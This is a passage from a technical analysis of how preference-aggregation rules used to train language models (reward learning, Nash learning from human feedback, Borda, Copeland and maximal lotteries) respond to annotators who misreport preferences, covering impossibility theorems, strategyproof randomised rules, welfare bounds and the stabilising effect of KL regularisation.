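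Copeland scores raised to any positive power qualify. Plain Copeland scores, which remove the gain from burying A, return A only 67% of the time on honest reports in the running example. Fifth powers raise this to 97%, but burying A then benefits the liar if a is below 0.48. As the power increases, the rule gets closer to choosing the Copeland winner outright, and the threshold approaches the ½ of a plain Copeland tie. All these rules pass the weak test, so passing it doesn't mean that few people have a reason to lie.

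Brandt and Lederer also prove a negative result that covers far more than maximal lotteries. With at least five responses, no rule can be weakly strategyproof if it

- depends only on pairwise margins,
- treats all responses alike, and
- never returns a response that everyone ranks below the same alternative.

The proof includes a case with three annotators in which one gains by misreporting under the maximal lottery, as the theorem predicts. When all three report honestly, the lottery gives probability one third each to the second annotator's first, third and fourth choices. If that annotator swaps their third and fourth choices in their report, the third choice's probability goes to their second choice instead. The annotator gains whatever values they place on the four responses, as long as those values match their true ranking.

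Pooled comparisons provide only pairwise margins, so the theorem also applies to Borda scoring and reward maximisation. To avoid its conclusion, a developer must collect more than pooled pairs, favour some responses in advance, or accept some unanimously inferior responses. Brandt and Lederer conjecture that no weakly strategyproof rule is both Condorcet-consistent and free of such responses. They prove this for rules that always choose uniformly at random from a set of responses, when there are at least five responses and an odd number of annotators, also at least five.

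A simpler change is to ignore the size of the margins and keep only the direction of each majority. Each response in a three-way cycle then gets probability one third. Hoang (2017), in *Strategy-Proofness of the Randomized Condorcet Voting System*, studies this version, which several earlier writers on maximal lotteries also used. Hoang proves that when there is a Condorcet winner, no single voter can gain by misreporting under PC. Within a certain class of rules based on pairwise comparisons, this is the only one that both selects the Condorcet winner and has that property. No rule that always selects Condorcet winners can prevent groups from gaining in every case, but this version does so when honest preferences are single-peaked.

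The honest preferences in the running example are single-peaked. Under Hoang's version, if the 45% lie, they get B and C equally often, and also ranking C over B has no effect until it makes C win. With margins included, the same lie gives them B four times as often as C. The group guarantee therefore doesn't extend to the version that uses margins, which is the one NLHF approximates. Hoang notes that voters in practice may be more cautious than PC assumes, which would make them even less willing to lie. That is true of B supporters with a above ½ when the result is one third each, but with margins included, B supporters with a up to 0.8 have reason to lie.

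### Narrow winners and the influence of a group

Kim and colleagues limit a group's influence with a condition they call population-bounded manipulability. It caps the probability of the group's favourite at γ₁w + γ₂, where w is the group's share of the population, γ₁ > 0 and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. In the running example, burying A gives B a probability of 40%, which is less than the group's 45% share of the electorate. The second lie, in which some of the group place C over B, can bring B's probability close to 80%.

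In Kim and colleagues' own counterexample, fewer annotators need to misreport, and each can misreport by less. A share ⅓ + ε of annotators rank response X first, ⅓ − ε rank Y first, and ⅓ rank Z first. Each group is evenly split about the other two responses. If everyone reports honestly, X beats Y by 2ε and Z by ε, and Z beats Y by ε. X is therefore the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery always returns it, however small ε is.

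Now the Z supporters all report Y over X. Half of them already think so, so only a sixth of the electorate has to lie, and only about a comparison that doesn't include Z. Y now leads X by ⅓ − 2ε, which completes a cycle as long as ε is below ⅙. By the cycle formula, that large margin is Z's weight, while X and Y have only ε each:

| ε | Lead of X over Z | Z's probability after the lie |
|---|---|---|
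| 1/12 | 8.3 points | 50% |
| 0.05 | 5 points | 70% |
| 0.01 | 1 point | 94% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 points | 99.4% |

Z's probability is 1 − 6ε. As ε shrinks, a group of one third gets its favourite almost every time, so no choice of γ₁ and γ₂ can make maximal lotteries pass the test. Borda scoring also fails, as does any rule under which a bare majority can win outright, so the test alone doesn't distinguish Borda from its Condorcet-consistent alternatives. The counterexample is still informative because the group is only a third of the electorate and gets nothing when it reports honestly. Kim and colleagues designed their own rule to pass the test.

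Narrow margins help misreporters in two ways. First, fewer people have to lie to reverse a contest, which is equally true under Copeland scoring. Second, maximal lotteries depend only on the ratios between margins, so multiplying every margin by ten leaves the lottery unchanged. If the honest margins are all tiny, a small amount of misreporting creates one that is much larger than the rest, and the cycle formula gives the corresponding response nearly all the probability. With ε at 0.01, Z reaches 50% once 2% of annotators have lied. If only the directions of the majorities counted, Z would get one third for any ε, which equals its supporters' share.

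The case of small ε is worth attention because a model's samples can be nearly tied. The example isn't a prediction, though, because it also requires each group to be evenly split about the other groups' favourites and the liars to know which narrow contest to reverse.

### From the lottery to a trained policy

Kim and colleagues treat NLHF as an exact implementation of maximal lotteries. Every example above applies unchanged if the list of responses is fixed, the pairwise probabilities are exact, there is no penalty and the game is solved exactly. If the 45% click C whenever they see it beside A, the equilibrium policy returns B 40% of the time. Real training meets none of these conditions, and the positive theorems depend on them more than the negative examples do.

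The proof that an annotator can't gain by lying alone under PC1 assumes that everybody's judgement of every pair carries equal weight. In practice, annotators label whichever pairs they are shown, and some label many more than others. Suppose A leads both B and C by 51% to 49%, B leads C by 75% to 25%, and one B supporter supplies 5% of the labels on A against C, all favouring A. If that person reverses all of those labels, C leads A by 54% to 46%. The lottery then changes from choosing A with certainty to choosing A 83% of the time, B 13% and C 3%. The annotator is now four times as likely to get B, which they prefer to A, as C, which they like less than A. An annotator with this many labels is equivalent to a small bloc, so the limit for groups applies.

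Annotators who label pairs can also give answers that fit no ranking, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. This gives liars more options than they usually have in the voting literature, but it doesn't weaken the proof for a lone liar, which depends only on how far one person can move each margin.

Sampling noise can reverse a narrow majority. If 51% of annotators prefer one response and 1,000 randomly drawn annotators label the pair, the less popular response wins about one time in four. An annotator who planned a misreport around the true margins could then find that the data already contain a cycle or a different winner.

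Solving the game approximately has a similar effect. On honest reports, a policy that always answers B wins 45% of the time against its toughest opponent, compared with 50% for the exact solution, so a training run that stopped within five points of the optimum could return B even if nobody lied. In Kim and colleagues' example with ε at 0.01, any of the three responses would be within one point of the optimum. The equilibrium may jump from one response to another when a narrow majority flips, but a policy trained against a changing opponent need not follow it, and the theorems don't establish where it would end up. The KL penalty in practical versions of NLHF also changes the equilibrium that training aims for.

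The preference model makes these effects harder to predict. It learns from labels on many prompts and estimates preferences for pairs that nobody has labelled, so false labels on A against C can alter its estimates for other responses that resemble A or C, including paraphrases of B. The cycle formula assumes that the three margins can change independently, which may not hold when a neural network estimates them. The spillover could make burying more effective or make it fail, and none of the theorems on maximal lotteries covers it.

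## What rules that never reward misreporting can achieve

The same lie can benefit the person who tells it under Borda scoring, Copeland scoring and maximal lotteries. Some rules never reward a lie, but two theorems from the 1970s show that there are few of them, and none can reliably return the Condorcet winner.

### The two Gibbard theorems

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that any deterministic, strategyproof rule that can return at least three different responses is a dictatorship, in which one fixed annotator always gets their favourite.

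The proof first shows that if X wins and one annotator changes their ranking without moving X below anything it used to be above, X still wins. Suppose Y won instead. The old ranking must have placed X above Y, or the annotator could have gained by switching to the new one. The new ranking then also places X above Y, so someone who sincerely held it could gain by reporting the old one, which the rule does not allow.

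If everyone ranks X first and Y last, X wins. If Y then moves to the top of one annotator's ranking after another, Y eventually wins, so at some point a single annotator, the pivot, changes the winner from X to Y. The last step needs a third response, Z. If everyone ranks Z above Y, then Y can't win, and the other annotators can move X to the bottom of their rankings without changing the result. X then wins with only the pivot's support, so it wins whenever the pivot ranks it first. Every response has such a pivot, and they must all be the same person, because otherwise two people could each force a different winner.

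By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic rule that can return any of three or more responses either sometimes rewards misreporting or always picks the same annotator's favorite. With three or more annotators, every deterministic Condorcet-consistent method therefore sometimes rewards misreporting, because it can return any response and lets the others outvote any one annotator.

In 1977 Gibbard proved a counterpart for rules that return lotteries, using the strong version of strategyproofness under stochastic dominance. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, set out two versions of it. In one, a rule is strategyproof exactly when swapping two neighbours in someone's ranking

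- leaves the probability of every other response unchanged, and
- never lowers the probability of the response that moves up.

To see why, take a ranking and the same ranking with neighbours X and Y swapped. Both have the same first response, the same top two, and so on, except for the top group that includes only one of X and Y. Someone who holds either ranking must not be able to make any of the shared groups more likely by reporting the other, so each of these groups has the same probability under both. Only the probabilities of X and Y can therefore differ. For the converse, an annotator can turn any false ranking into their true one by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Each swap can only move probability from a response they like less to one they like more.

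According to the other version, every strategyproof rule is a mixture of *unilaterals*, which depend on one annotator's ranking, and *duples*, which only choose between two fixed responses. The swap conditions suggest why. When an annotator swaps X and Y, the amount of probability that moves can depend only on which of the other annotators prefer X to Y and on where the pair sits in the annotator's own ranking. Gibbard showed that these two influences add up, with the first corresponding to the duples and the second to the unilaterals.

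Brandt and colleagues also use the swap conditions to give a short proof that a rule that never rewards misreporting can't be Condorcet consistent, even if it uses lotteries. In the three-annotator cycle from earlier, the annotator who ranks A over B over C can make C the Condorcet winner by swapping B and C, so a Condorcet-consistent rule must then give A probability zero. Under the swap conditions, that swap can't change A's probability, so it was already zero. By symmetry, B and C also had probability zero, which is impossible because the three probabilities must sum to one.

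### Drawing responses in proportion to a score

A rule can still use everyone's comparisons without rewarding lies. Instead of returning the response with the highest Borda or Copeland score, it can return each response with probability proportional to its score. In the running example:

| Rule | Labels | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional Borda | Honest | 43.3% | 40.0% | 16.7% |
| Proportional Borda | 45% bury A | 28.3% | 40.0% | 31.7% |
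| Proportional Copeland | Honest | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Proportional Copeland | 45% bury A | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

When B's supporters bury A, B's probability stays the same under both rules, but some probability moves from A, their second choice, to their last choice. This lowers their expected utility by 0.15a under proportional Borda and by 0.33a under proportional Copeland, where a is again the value they place on A.

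For proportional Borda, the general proof takes only a few lines. With m responses, each annotator gives m − 1 points to the response they report first, m − 2 to the next, and so on down to none. The total number of points is the same whatever anyone reports, so an annotator's own ballot adds to their expected utility an amount proportional to

Σ (points given to y) · u(y)

and nothing they do changes what the other ballots add. Suppose a ballot places a response directly above one that the annotator likes better. Swapping the two moves one point to the better response, which increases the sum by the difference in utility. The sum is therefore largest when the points follow the true ranking. This is the rearrangement inequality, which holds for any utilities and any reports by others. The proof also covers groups whose members share a ranking, such as the 45%, because every ballot they cast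 adds most when it is honest.

Both rules can also be carried out by first drawing two responses at random. Proportional Borda then draws an annotator at random and returns whichever response that annotator prefers. Proportional Copeland returns the majority's choice, or picks one of the two with equal probability if they tie. Neither rule rewards misreporting, because annotators can't influence which pair is drawn, and with only two options, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. Each label affects only its own pair, so annotators also can't gain by giving contradictory labels that fit no ranking. According to Brandt and colleagues, Barberà first identified these rules as strategyproof, and several later authors rediscovered them. Barberà also showed that every strategyproof rule that treats all annotators and all responses alike is a mixture of two types. One type assigns probability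 by position in each ranking, and the other by the number of supporters in each pairwise contest. Proportional Borda belongs to both types.

A developer could approximate proportional Borda by training a model to imitate the winning response in each label. If every pair appears equally often and the model fits the data exactly, it returns each response with probability equal to that response's share of the wins.

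Ordinary reward fitting uses the same Borda information, so its vulnerability to burying comes from what happens after the scores are computed. Raising the Borda scores to a power before drawing a response gives a range of rules between proportional Borda and simply picking the highest score:

| Probability proportional to | A on honest labels | B supporters who gain if all 45% bury A |
|---|---|---|
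| Borda score | 43% | None |
| Its square | 50% | Those with a below 0.17 |
| Its fifth power | 60% | Those with a below 0.57 |
| Its tenth power | 69% | Those with a below 0.87 |
| Highest score only | 100% | All |

The more a policy favours the top score, the more B gains when A's score falls. A strong KL penalty reduces this effect but doesn't make the policy strategyproof, because the policy still depends exponentially on reward.

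### How little a strategyproof rule can promise

Proportional Copeland returns the Condorcet winner two thirds of the time in the running example, but only because there are three responses. Brandt and colleagues prove that with at least three annotators and m responses, no strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability above

2/m

Proportional Copeland reaches this bound exactly. With three or more responses, it is the only strategyproof rule that does so while treating all annotators equally and all responses equally.

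The bound holds for rules that draw a pair at random because any given response is in the pair only 2/m of the time. For rules that assign probability by position, consider profiles in which about half of the responses could each become the Condorcet winner if annotators reordered only the other responses. Such reordering can't change a response's probability under these rules, so all of those responses must already have the guaranteed probability. If the guarantee exceeded the bound, their probabilities would sum to more than 1. Barberà's theorem then covers mixtures of the two types. For rules that treat annotators or responses unequally, Brandt and colleagues average the rule over every way of relabelling them, which preserves both strategyproofness and the guarantee.

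These rules can also return responses that everyone considers worse than some particular alternative. Here is what the formulas of Brandt and colleagues give for ten responses and 101 annotators:

| Rule | Least a Condorcet winner can get | Most a unanimously inferior response can get |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 0% | 0% |
| Even draw among all responses | 10% | 10% |
| Proportional Borda | 10.1% | 17.8% |
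| Proportional Copeland | 20% | 17.8% |

This seems to make both proportional rules impractical for a language model. Suppose the pool contains A, B, C and seven pieces of gibberish that everyone ranks below all three. Of the 45 possible pairs, 21 contain only gibberish, so both rules return gibberish 47% of the time. The rules are more usable on a short list of good candidates, but then whoever draws up the list has much of the power over the outcome.

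Mixing rules doesn't avoid the problem. Brandt and colleagues show that if a strategyproof rule for choosing among m responses never gives a unanimously inferior response a probability above (1 − ε)/m, it must act as a random dictatorship with probability at least ε. With ten responses, a limit of 1% therefore means at least 90% random dictatorship. They also show that, with at least four responses and five annotators, a strategyproof rule that guarantees a Condorcet winner probability α must sometimes give a unanimously inferior response a probability of at least α(m − 2)/(m − 1). A developer using such a rule can therefore raise the guaranteed chance of the majority's choice only by accepting a higher chance of bad answers.

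### Estimating first choices from pairwise totals

In the running example, random dictatorship returns A 30% of the time, B 45% and C 25%. It is strategyproof because annotators affect the result only when they are drawn, and then they get the response they named. Gibbard proved that only random dictatorships, with equal or unequal chances for each annotator, are strategyproof and never return a response when every annotator prefers a particular alternative. However, they never return a compromise that nobody ranks first, even if it is everyone's second choice and beats every other response by majority.

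Pooled comparisons can't implement random dictatorship. Kim and colleagues prove this with the two profiles that have identical pairwise totals but different favourites. Random dictatorship gives each response a probability of one third on the first profile. On the second, it gives A two thirds, B zero and C one third. A method that uses only the totals must return the same lottery for both profiles, so it can't match random dictatorship on both.

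A developer can implement random dictatorship by keeping track of who supplied each label. If one randomly chosen annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt, as in OpenAI's labelling, a policy that maximises freely adjustable rewards already amounts to random dictatorship on that prompt.

Kim and colleagues' proposal estimates the favourites from the totals. For each response, take its result in its worst contest:

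u(y) = the smallest P(y ≻ y′) over all y′ other than y

Everyone whose favourite response is y picks it in every contest that includes it, so their share of the electorate can't exceed u(y). The rule returns each response y with probability proportional to u(y). It is monotonic, and it never returns a response when everyone prefers the same alternative to it.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst contest, honest | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
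| Probability, honest | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| Worst contest, A buried | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Probability, A buried | 30% | 45% | 25% |

Burying A raises B's probability by 9 points, raises C's by 5 and lowers A's by 14, so it benefits B supporters whose a is below 0.64. The lie has no effect until more than 20% of annotators tell it, because until then A's worst contest is against B. Beyond that point, every additional liar helps, and the threshold for a stays at 0.64 however many there are.

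The group's gain is limited, though. B's supporters already rank it first, so they can't improve its worst contest and can only make the other responses look worse. But every other response keeps the votes of its own supporters, so the other worst-contest figures always add up to at least 1 − w, where w is the group's share. The favourite's probability after a lie is therefore at most

u / (u + 1 − w)

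which for B is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.55), or 45%. The lie in the table reaches this limit, and the resulting lottery is the one that a random dictatorship would return. The cap matches the group's share only because u and w are equal here. If a fifth of annotators favour a response that wins 60% in its worst contest, the cap is 43%. It never exceeds (1 + w)/2, which is how the rule meets Kim and colleagues' condition of population-bounded manipulability.

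Kim and colleagues call this a weak form of strategyproofness, but they mean a limit on how likely a group can make its favourite response. The rule meets all three conditions in Brandt and Lederer's negative result, so with five or more responses a single annotator can sometimes gain by misreporting, under any utilities consistent with their ranking.

It is also limited in how well it can represent groups. If every contest is tied, for instance, the totals look the same whether support is evenly spread or half the annotators share a favourite that the other half rank last. Kim and colleagues use this case to prove that with m responses, no method based on the totals can guarantee every favourite a probability of more than 2/m times its supporters' share.

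They also offer a sharper version that multiplies each u(y) by e^(β·u(y)), where β is separate from the setting in the KL penalty. As β grows, the rule approaches one that always picks the response that does best in its worst contest, which is Condorcet-consistent. That limiting rule would return A on honest labels and B after the lie, so every B supporter would again gain by misreporting.

### The worst case for welfare

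Kleine Buening and colleagues study how much requiring strategyproofness reduces average utility. In their setting, k annotators each label n fixed pairs of responses, and the developer knows who supplied which labels. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, and their labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The aim is a policy that maximises the annotators' average utility.

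Two existing methods for handling diverse preferences reward lying. The first maximises a cautious estimate of average utility. Suppose one annotator values only the first of two features and another values only the second. Response X has ½ of each feature, and response Y has ¾ of the first and none of the second. If both annotators are honest, the total utility is 1 for X and ¾ for Y, so X wins and the first annotator gets a utility of ½. If that annotator claims to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, X's total falls to ½, Y wins, and the annotator gets ¾. The second method, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the utility of the worst-off annotator, and it also rewards lying in a similar example.

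In another example, everyone except one annotator wants X. That annotator gets a tiny benefit ε from Y, which is also rich in a feature that nobody cares about. If the annotator claims to value that feature strongly, Y wins and nearly all the achievable welfare is lost. The other annotators' preferences are weak, each only 1/(k − 1) as strong as the one the liar reports. Kleine Buening and colleagues define welfare as an average, but the figures in this proof are totals. If B is the largest allowed size of a preference vector and L that of a feature vector, the loss in average welfare is about BL/k. With exact estimates, one liar who stays within the limit B can never reduce average welfare by more than 4BL/k under this method. A single liar can therefore destroy nearly all the achievable welfare when it is small, but can't do much harm to a large pool of annotators with strong preferences.

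Kleine Buening and colleagues' main negative result is that, with k annotators, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, they say this suggests "a fundamental trade-off" between honest labelling and welfare. For deterministic policies, the result follows from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one annotator's preferences or choose between at most two responses. If it follows one annotator, that annotator might slightly prefer X to Y while everyone else values Y highly and X hardly at all. Returning X then gives a total utility of about 1, when Y would have given about k. A method that chooses between two responses can do just as badly when everyone wants a third.

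The proof for randomised policies has a gap. It assumes that every strategyproof lottery is a mixture of dictatorships and duples, but Gibbard's theorem also allows unilaterals, which need not return an annotator's favourite. One such rule draws an annotator at random and returns one of their top two responses with equal probability. It is strategyproof by the rearrangement argument. In the case Kleine Buening and colleagues use, every annotator has a different favourite, all share a second choice that is almost as good, and everything else is nearly worthless. The rule returns the shared choice half the time, so it achieves about half of the best possible welfare, not 1/k.

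Changing the example seems to repair the proof. In the new example, the shared response is in r-th place, below r − 1 responses that nobody else values, and each annotator values all r almost equally. Averaging over relabellings again reduces the problem to rules that treat all annotators alike and all responses alike. Under these rules, the unilaterals can't give a lower place more probability than a higher one, so the shared response gets at most 1/r from them, and at most 2/m from the duples. For large r and m, the achievable share of welfare returns to 1/k. This repair covers rules that use only rankings, and a rule that also uses the strength of people's preferences would need a further argument.

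Even if the 1/k bound holds in full, it is a poor guide to how these rules perform in ordinary disagreements. Suppose every annotator in the running example values their second choice at half their first and their last choice at zero. A has the highest average utility, 0.65. Random dictatorship achieves 81% of that, proportional Borda 87% and proportional Copeland 97%, whereas the worst-case bound with 20 annotators would be 5%.

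### Taking medians instead of averages

Other researchers have proposed paying annotators in ways that make honesty worthwhile. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical, and instead restrict the problem so that a nearly strategyproof method can approach the best policy. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each annotator's labels.
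2. Around each fit, mark out a region that very probably contains the annotator's true weights.
3. Take the median across annotators for each feature, considering every combination of weights in these regions.
4. Choose the policy whose average utility is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

The crucial assumption is that a policy can adjust the average level of each feature independently, say anywhere between −1 and 1. The best policy then sets a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. With exact weights, this is a majority vote on each feature. An annotator who likes a feature gains nothing by exaggerating and can only lose by claiming to dislike it. The assumption replaces one choice among many responses with a series of two-way choices, for which majority voting is strategyproof.

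The running example doesn't satisfy this assumption, because raising the probability of A must lower that of B or C. Features such as length, formality and caution might come closer to satisfying it, but a real model can't freely combine every level of every feature. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the results to multi-step tasks under a similar assumption, and leave nonlinear rewards and restricted policies for later work.

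Because the weights are estimates, the method is only approximately strategyproof. With d features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the most annotator i can gain by lying is of order

κ_i · √(d/n)

Here κ_i is larger when the pairs shown to the annotator reveal little about some features. The pairs have to cover every policy that a lie might lead to, not only the best one, because otherwise an annotator could exploit a feature that the labels barely measure. An annotator may still have a reason to exaggerate a true preference, since estimation error is less likely to flip the sign of a stronger one. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this exaggeration can't make the outcome worse.

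When everyone is honest, their bound on the shortfall in average welfare is of order

√(d/k) + κ* · k · √(d/n)

where κ* is the corresponding measure of coverage for the best policy alone. More annotators reduce the first term but increase the second. If κ* is about 1, the terms are equal when n = k³, which for 100 annotators means a million labels each. The factor k may come from the proof technique, because in any one feature a median moves no further than the largest change among the weights.

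The first term depends on a stronger assumption than Kleine Buening and colleagues state. The proof uses a lemma that the median weight approaches the average weight as the number of annotators grows. This is true if opinions are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general. Suppose 60% of annotators give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −1. The median is 0.1 and the average is −0.34, so the method maximises a feature that it should minimise, and average utility is −0.34 instead of 0.34. More annotators and labels don't fix this, because the method converges to the best policy only if the median and average weights have the same sign for every feature. Otherwise, a nearly indifferent majority can override a minority with strong preferences.

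## Stability, and how regularisation limits one annotator's influence

Suppose 1,001 annotators compare two responses and 501 of them prefer the first. A policy that maximises fitted reward, a maximal lottery and Copeland scoring will all give the first response every time. If one of the 501 changes sides, all three will give the second every time. Nobody gains by lying when there are only two responses, but with three or more, a lie about one pair can cause a similar switch by changing which response wins a pairwise contest or has the highest total.

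Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy responds more smoothly to changes in the population than reward maximisation does. In their three-response cycle, the first type of person makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and the other two types make up 1/3 + ε/2 each. The Nash policy gives the first two responses probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and the third 1/3 − ε, so it changes smoothly with ε. Reward maximisation switches from always giving the first response to always giving the second as ε passes zero. The smoothness depends on the cycle, in which all three majority margins are about a third. When a Condorcet winner has only a narrow majority, a small change in the population can make the Nash policy jump too, which is how a third of the electorate could take nearly all the probability in the example with narrow margins.

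These jumps occur under rules without a regularisation penalty. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) equates RLHF with Borda and NLHF with maximal lotteries only when the limit on distance from the reference policy does not bind.

### How a penalty turns the jump into a slope

Halpern and colleagues write the regularised game as

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

Each player pays for their own distance from the reference and collects what the opponent pays, so the game stays symmetric and zero-sum. A larger τ means a stronger penalty, and 1/τ plays the part that β played in reward learning. The game has exactly one equilibrium. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, gives its form:

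π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(P(y ≻ π*)/τ)

Here P(y ≻ π*) is the chance that y beats a response drawn from the policy itself, so the policy appears on both sides of the equation. In reward learning, by contrast, the reward is fixed before policy training starts.

With two responses the equation has an exact solution. Let p be the share of annotators who prefer A, and q the probability that the policy gives A. Against a draw from the policy, A wins with probability q/2 + (1 − q)p and B with probability q(1 − p) + (1 − q)/2. The difference is p − ½ whatever q is, so

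log(q/(1 − q)) = log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) + (p − ½)/τ

With p = 0.55, τ = 0.1 and an even reference, the log-odds are 0.5 and the policy gives A with probability q of about 62%. If one annotator in 1,000 changes sides, p moves by 0.001 and the log-odds by 0.01. The slope of the logistic curve is at most ¼, so q moves by at most 0.0025. Without the penalty, that annotator could move q from 0 to 1.

### A cap on what one annotator can gain

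*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) gives a general bound for longer lists. The paper studies how to pick the best language model for each kind of prompt, and adapts a known stability result to show that the equilibrium changes by at most the change in payoffs divided by the strength of the regularisation. Its assumptions allow penalties such as the sum of squared probabilities, but not the KL penalty, whose slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. The bound still holds for KL because the equilibrium gives some probability to every response that the reference can produce, and a direct proof is short.

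Let π and π′ be the equilibria for two sets of pairwise probabilities, P and P′, and let d = π − π′.

1. Take logarithms of the two fixed-point equations, subtract one from the other, multiply by d(y) and sum over y. The left side becomes KL(π ‖ π′) + KL(π′ ‖ π), which by Pinsker's inequality is at least (Σ|d(y)|)².
2. The right side is 1/τ times the sum of d(y) · [P(y ≻ π) − P′(y ≻ π′)]. The part due to the change of opponent adds up to zero, because the majority margins are antisymmetric.
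3. The part due to the change in labels is at most Σ|d(y)| times the largest change in any pairwise probability. Dividing both sides by Σ|d(y)| gives

Σ |π(y) − π′(y)| ≤ (largest change in any pairwise probability) / τ

One of N equally weighted annotators can change each pairwise probability by at most 1/N, and half of the sum on the left is the total probability that moves. If utilities run from 0 to 1, no lie can therefore gain an annotator more than

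ε = 1/(2τN)

This makes the rule ε-strategyproof in the sense defined at the start. With τ = 0.1 and 1,000 annotators, ε is 0.005. This is twice its value for two responses, because with three or more, an annotator can help one response and hurt another in their contests with a third.

Actual gains can be far below the cap. In the running example with these settings and an even reference, one B supporter who buries A raises B's probability by about 0.003 percentage points and lowers A's by about 0.027. The supporter gains only if they value A less than about a tenth as much as B. The penalty has a drawback, though, because even one liar now changes the lottery slightly, whereas burying had no effect on the unpenalised lottery until a quarter of the annotators did it.

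N is the number of labels on a pair, so the size of the workforce doesn't matter by itself. An annotator who supplies a share λ of the labels on a pair has an influence of at most λ/(2τ). If one person labels each pair, as Xiao and colleagues say is usual, λ is 1 and the cap at τ = 0.1 is 5, which sets no limit on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten labels per pair, each from a different annotator, the cap falls to 0.5. When a preference model generalises from one prompt to another, the bound applies to the change in the model's estimates, which can't be calculated from the number of annotators.

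### Coordinated groups

For a group with share w the cap grows to w/(2τ). At τ = 0.1, a bloc of 1% could move at most 5 points of probability and a bloc of 10% at most 50. From 20% upwards the bound allows any outcome, so it says nothing about the 45% who favour B, and the fixed-point equation has to be solved for them directly. These are the solutions with an even reference:

| Penalty τ | Honest A / B / C | 45% bury A | B supporters who gain |
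|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 0 / 0 | 50 / 40 / 10 | Those with a below 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 99 / 1 / 0 | 47 / 43 / 10 | Those with a below 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 59 / 37 / 4 | 31 / 50 / 19 | Those with a below 0.46 |
| 1 | 37 / 35 / 28 | 32 / 36 / 33 | Those with a below 0.06 |

A weak penalty doesn't protect against the group. At τ = 0.01 slightly more B supporters gain than before, because once the lie has created a cycle, the pull towards a uniform reference adds a little to B. At τ = 1 hardly anyone gains, but honest labels also have little effect on the result.

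The penalty works much better against the lie that exploited narrow margins. Without the penalty, when honest margins were one or two percentage points, the group of one third got its favourite 94% of the time by misreporting. With τ = 0.1 and an even reference, it gets its favourite 33% of the time when it reports honestly and 36% when it lies. Unlike in the unpenalised lottery, the absolute size of the margins now matters, and one point is small compared with a τ of 0.1.

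### Whether ordinary reward learning gets the same protection

Ma and colleagues cite an ICML 2026 paper by Ezgi Korkmaz, *The Axiomatic Value of Regularization in AI Alignment from Human Preferences*, for its analysis of how regularisation affects voting rules. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, an ICML abstract that seems to describe the same work under another title, reports proofs that regularisation improves the properties of the von Neumann winner (another name for the maximal lottery), while the Borda count still fails key axioms when regularised. It concludes that developers have a principled reason to prefer the Nash-type methods. The abstract does not mention exact or approximate strategyproofness and gives no constants, so it is weak evidence about lying in particular. On the cap derived above, Borda does just as well as those methods.

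Suppose each response is scored by its average win rate against a fixed set of opponents, and the policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(win rate/τ). One annotator can raise one response's win rate and lower another's by at most 1/N each. The log-odds between any two responses then change by at most 2/(τN), which moves at most 1/(2τN) of the probability. This is the same cap as for the Nash policy. The protection comes from combining a bounded score with a penalty and doesn't depend on majorities.

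Bradley-Terry rewards behave in the same way near a tie. With two responses and an even reference, the reward-trained policy has log-odds of β · log(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.55 and β = 2.5, it gives A 62% of the time, and one annotator in 1,000 moves that by about 0.0024, almost exactly as in the Nash policy with τ = 0.1. The same pair of settings also makes the two methods nearly agree on honest labels in the running example, which allows a fairer comparison than equal values of β and 1/τ would:

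| Method | Honest A / B / C | 45% bury A | B supporters who gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learning, β = 2.5 | 57 / 40 / 3 | 18 / 58 / 25 | Those with a below 0.45 |
| Nash policy, τ = 0.1 | 59 / 37 / 4 | 31 / 50 / 19 | Those with a below 0.46 |

Almost the same people gain from the lie under both methods. The lie has a larger effect under reward learning, where B gains 18 points instead of 13 and A loses 40 instead of 28. Still, much of the difference between Borda and maximal lotteries disappears once both have the same moderate penalty. This is one made-up electorate, and the two methods may differ more in others.

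The Bradley-Terry and Nash policies differ in stability near unanimity. Bradley-Terry rewards have no upper limit, so when almost everyone agrees, one label can change them enormously. Suppose all 1,000 annotators prefer A to B, β is 1, and the reference policy gives A only once in a thousand answers. The trained policy then always gives A. If one annotator switches to B, the odds in favour of A become 999 from the labels times 1/999 from the reference policy, which is 1, so the trained policy gives A half the time. For the Nash policy with a comparable penalty of τ = 0.25, the same switch changes the probability of A by at most 0.1 percentage points.

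The small penalty on large rewards used earlier prevents this. Applied to the reward gap with λ = 0.01, it limits the gap under unanimity to 3.36, and one dissenter lowers that by only 0.02. But in the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, where decisive annotators otherwise have no reason to lie, adding a penalty of strength ρ on the squared length of the parameter vector θ̂ shifts the deployed policy's impact by exactly −ρθ̂. This shift depends on everybody's labels, so honest labels may no longer be exactly optimal, although the possible gain from lying shrinks as ρ does.

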